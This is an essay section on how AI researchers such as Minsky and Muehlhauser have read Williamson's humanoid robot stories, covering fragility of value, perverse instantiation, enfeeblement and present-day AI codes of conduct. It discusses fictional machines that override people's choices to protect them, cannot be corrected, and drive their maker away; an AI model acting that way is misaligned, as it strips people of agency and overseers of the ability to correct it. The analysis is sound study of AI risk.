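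Williamson voted Libertarian in the 1990s, according to Monsen, but his remarks to McCaffery a few years earlier are hard to match to any party. He called himself an individualist, suspicious of society's control, but he also thought people are born as "naked, screaming animals" whom society has to civilise. He said China, where children learned early to sacrifice everything for the state or the party, seemed to be doing relatively well, and he suspected the future would be like that. He regretted this because he valued Americans' freedom and could see it disappearing in the next century or so.

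## How AI researchers have used the stories

In 1984 Marvin Minsky, director of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, used "With Folded Hands" as an example of how a powerful program meant to help people could go wrong. The example appears in his afterword to a new edition of Vernor Vinge's short novel *True Names* (1981).

### Minsky's three risks

Most of Minsky's afterword is about how people control things they don't understand. People can drive a car without knowing how the engine works, and walk without knowing how their leg muscles work together. Minsky expected that programmers would likewise stop spelling out each step and state what they wanted, and "immense, intelligent, intention-understanding programs" would write the code. In his own file of the essay, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), he warns that this brings three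 serious risks.

One risk Minsky describes is leaving the choice of means to a servant. The more methods the servant may use, the more ways a wish can go wrong, and the master may not notice until it is too late to turn back. His examples are old stories such as Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and W. W. Jacobs' "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

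People like to think that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly enough. Minsky thought this was self-deception, because it assumed a pure self inside with unmixed wishes, and "we simply aren't made that way". If he was right, a better language for giving orders would help only up to a point, because the wishes themselves are confused.

The last risk, which he called the ultimate one, was that people would be tempted to build programs that learn and keep increasing their own power, partly to save themselves the work of deciding what they want. He suggested that anyone offered three wishes by a genie would use the first to ask what to wish for. "The slightest accident of careless design" could lead such powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

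Marvin Minsky describes Williamson's robots as machines with "allegedly benevolent" goals, and says their "purpose is to protect us from ourselves". He lists them with three fictional computers. Colossus, in D. F. Jones's novel of that name, decides to save people from an enemy they don't suspect. HAL, Arthur C. Clarke's shipboard computer, decides that the crew can't properly appreciate their own mission. The Mailman, in *True Names*, has ambitions of its own. Minsky said he was inclined to fear the HAL scenario most.

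The humanoids are a better example of the first two risks than of the one Minsky used them to illustrate. Sledge let Humanoid Central choose all the means, and he thought he knew what he wanted until a stranger crossed a lava field to kill him. But he locked the Prime Directive on purpose, so his design was not careless.

Minsky may have admired Williamson long before 1984. Frederik Pohl, a science fiction writer and Williamson's friend and collaborator, wrote in his introduction to *The Best of Jack Williamson* (1978) that Minsky had asked to meet Williamson a few years earlier. According to Pohl, Minsky told Williamson that *The Humanoids* was "the best nontechnical description of the way real artificial intelligence was likely to operate" yet written. Pohl was repeating a conversation between two other people, one of them his friend.

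According to the author's note in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980), MIT was still teaching the novel to graduate students in artificial intelligence as an example of where computer science might lead. This claim comes from a publisher's paperback, not a course record. Minsky's afterword makes both reports easier to believe, although it mentions only the novelette, in one sentence. If Pohl reported the remark correctly, Minsky was probably thinking of the humanoids' goals rather than how they were built. In the afterword, he describes the brain as a huge assembly of different sub-machines with no central way of working, which is nearly the opposite of Humanoid Central.

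### Muehlhauser's timeline

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. That year he posted a timeline on the discussion site Less Wrong under the user name lukeprog. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, from an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler up to 1993. The entry for 1947 is Williamson's "With Folded Hands". Muehlhauser credits the story with introducing two ideas. The first is that human values are complex and fragile, which matters when giving a machine goals. The second is perverse instantiation, in which a machine meets its goal in a way its makers didn't intend.

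Complexity of value is the claim that what people value has many parts and no short rule can capture it. Fragility of value is the further claim that a rule that omits just one important part can lose most of what people care about. To illustrate the difference, suppose a good life has three parts, safety, comfort and freedom, each scored from 0 to 1. Aurora's ordinary life scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. Under the humanoids she has perfect safety and comfort but almost no freedom, so her life scores 1, 1 and 0.05.

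If the parts simply add up, her average changes little:

(0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77 before, and (1 + 1 + 0.05) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.68 after.

If each part is worth having only together with the others, multiplying them is a better model:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45 before, and 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 after.

Value has three parts in both versions, so it is complex in both, but it is fragile only in the second, where Aurora loses almost nine-tenths of what she had. A machine that scores only safety and comfort would record an improvement in both cases. Williamson wrote the story to make the second version feel right, and most readers probably agree that a padded house doesn't make up for being unable to leave it. But he chose what happens to Aurora, so her misery illustrates the fragility of value without being evidence for it.

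Perverse instantiation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for fulfilling a goal as stated in a way that defeats its author's purpose. Muehlhauser borrowed the term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before the book came out. In one of the book's examples, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The operation that leaves Sledge happy is very close to this, if happiness was part of what he meant the humanoids to provide.

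Wei Dai, a regular contributor to Less Wrong, doubted that the timeline had been worth Muehlhauser's effort. He wrote that most people on the site had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first had an idea didn't seem to help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that his assistants had done most of the work. He thought the history could discourage hero worship by showing how many people had contributed, and could help in estimating how often people reach the same conclusions about AI independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, but admitted that he hadn't found one.

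Muehlhauser concedes a good deal to Wei Dai here, since by his own account "With Folded Hands" contained nothing that a well-read AI safety researcher of 2012 didn't already know. His point about independent discovery is good in general, but Williamson is an awkward example of it. Minsky had read the story, and Muehlhauser cites Minsky's afterword in the same entry, so at least some of the later agreement came from people reading one another's work.

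### Testing the diagnoses

People who summarise the story often say that the humanoids take their orders too literally. The novelist David Brin comes close to this in his undated essay *Jack Williamson*, where he writes that the horror of the story is that "our creations betray us by doing exactly what they had been told". But the humanoids do exactly what they were told only when the instructions are Sledge's. When Underhill tells a humanoid to get out of his kitchen, it stays. Their rule includes the word "obey", and a truly literal machine would have had to give that word some weight.

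The rule is still a misspecified goal, because Sledge would later have worded it differently. But more careful drafting probably wouldn't have saved him, since the rule matched what he wanted when he wrote it, and he only later found out what was missing.

The idea that the goal omits most of what people value explains more of the story, including the needles, the novels and the doorknobs, none of which matter to a machine concerned with safety. But one bad rule is weak support for the claim that every short rule must fail, since somebody might find a better one. *The Humanoids* strengthens the case with a second short rule, the rebels' amendment, which would have saved Ruth only by leaving Forester free to fire his missiles. The rules in the two books fail in opposite directions, which is roughly what complexity of value would lead one to expect.

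A longer and better list of values would still have had gaps, and Sledge would have locked it too. The lack of correctability therefore explains why the mistake lasted for decades even though its inventor had recognised it, which the missing values alone don't explain. It doesn't explain why the humanoids went wrong in the first place. This explanation also assumes that people would have corrected the humanoids if they could. But Aurora was delighted with them at first, and anyone they had already operated on would have voted to keep them.

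*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) cites the humanoids, along with machines imagined by E. M. Forster and Isaac Asimov, as early examples of machines that manage people instead of destroying them. The resulting condition is usually called enfeeblement, a term that the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses for people's loss of skill and control as machines do and decide more for them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues count it among the catastrophic risks of AI. In the passage that Clark quotes, it comes about gradually, "not from a violent coup by AIs", and leaves humanity "no longer in effective control".

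The end of "With Folded Hands" looks like enfeeblement, but the losses come in a different order. Enfeebled people first lose their skills through disuse, then lose control because they can no longer manage without the machines. In Two Rivers, people lose control first, within weeks. Underhill can still drive, run a business and open a door when the humanoids stop him from doing so. His daughter Gay, who gives up the violin without being told to, is a much better example of enfeeblement, as are the scholars of Wing IV.

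### Whether Williamson was first

McCaffery told Williamson in their interview that people now recognised "With Folded Hands" as "pioneering this idea", meaning the idea of supposedly benevolent machines or governments destroying people. The story's inclusion in Muehlhauser's timeline of novel ideas implies something similar. How accurate the claim is depends on which idea one means.

Forster described dependence on machines much earlier, in "The Machine Stops" (1909). His people live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the touch of a button. They come to worship it and forget how to repair it, and when it breaks down they die. Muehlhauser leaves the story out. It is a better account of enfeeblement than Williamson's, because Forster's people let their abilities decline without anyone forcing them to. But their disaster comes from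 a machine that fails, while in Two Rivers nothing ever breaks down, so knowing how to repair the machines would not help Underhill.

Asimov has a stronger claim to the idea of a protective rule that causes trouble. According to Silverberg (2015), in *Robert Silverberg's Reflections*, he devised the Three Laws of Robotics in December 1940. He wanted to get away from tales of robots that turn on their makers, which Stoddard notes he attributed to a "Frankenstein complex", but he kept finding problems in his own laws. "Little Lost Robot", in which robots drag physicists out of harmless radiation, appeared in *Astounding* in March 1947, four months before "With Folded Hands". Given how long magazines take to print a story, Williamson may have finished his before he could have read Asimov's.

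Williamson applied the same kind of rule to everyone, not just a few physicists, and removed the manufacturer who could change it. Stories of wishes that come true horribly are far older than either writer, as Minsky's examples show. But Williamson seems to have been the first, in 1947, to combine a kindly rule, a machine that works perfectly and a world in which nobody can change either. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" has much the same combination but came later.

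### The comparison with present-day AI

In a column for *Asimov's Science Fiction* at the end of 2024, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg called "With Folded Hands" "probably the best story ever written about robots". He suggested that Optimus Generation 2, Tesla's human-shaped robot, was Williamson's invention come true, along with its worst drawbacks. The likeness is mostly physical. A walking robot that carries boxes isn't required to protect its owner from needles, and the owner can switch it off. The humanoids were dangerous because of Humanoid Central and its rule, so software is the better place to look for a parallel.

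Even there the parallel is loose, because a present-day AI model has no counterpart to the one rule in Central's relays. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns to predict what comes next. They then train it further, rewarding the kinds of answers they want. Its goals depend on all of that training, and its developers can't simply look them up. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) makes the related argument that modern systems don't fit Asimov's laws, which assume that harm, obedience and self-preservation can be divided into separate rules. The paper contrasts those laws with research in which a machine starts out unsure of what people want and works with them to find out. A humanoid built that way would have had some reason to treat Aurora's tears as evidence of what she wanted.

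Williamson's story leaves out a kind of failure that training adds, so reading it does little to prepare people for that failure. The humanoids perfectly follow the bad rule Sledge gave them. A company could write an excellent description of how its model should behave and still end up with a model that behaves differently, because the training didn't work as intended.

Companies do write such descriptions, and they are much longer than the Prime Directive. None of the researchers above compares them with Williamson's rule, so the comparison here is new and rests only on its own reasoning. OpenAI explains its latest version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). It names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a person's instructions are ordinarily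 the clearest sign of what that person wants. All of this applies within OpenAI's firm limits and under human oversight.

On paper, OpenAI's Model Spec nearly reverses the humanoids' priorities. The humanoids put guarding people far above obeying them and gave human agency no weight. A model that followed the Model Spec would normally let Aurora cook. But OpenAI also wants its models to use judgment where their instructions don't cover a case, and a model that weighs care and harm for itself is partly deciding what is good for people, as the humanoids did. Much then depends on whether people can overrule it. Sledge couldn't change the humanoids' one-sentence directive, but OpenAI can at least change the Model Spec, and in October it dropped much of the document's detailed guidance on style.

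Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct deals with correction more directly. It ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The humanoids broke both requirements when they forced Sledge off his own planet. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a written requirement to accept shutdown doesn't guarantee that a model will accept it.

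Such a requirement also does not remove the danger that the wrong people might take control of the machine, which Sledge built his lock to prevent. A company or a government can lower that risk by dividing the authority among several people who watch one another, but Sledge was working alone and could not.
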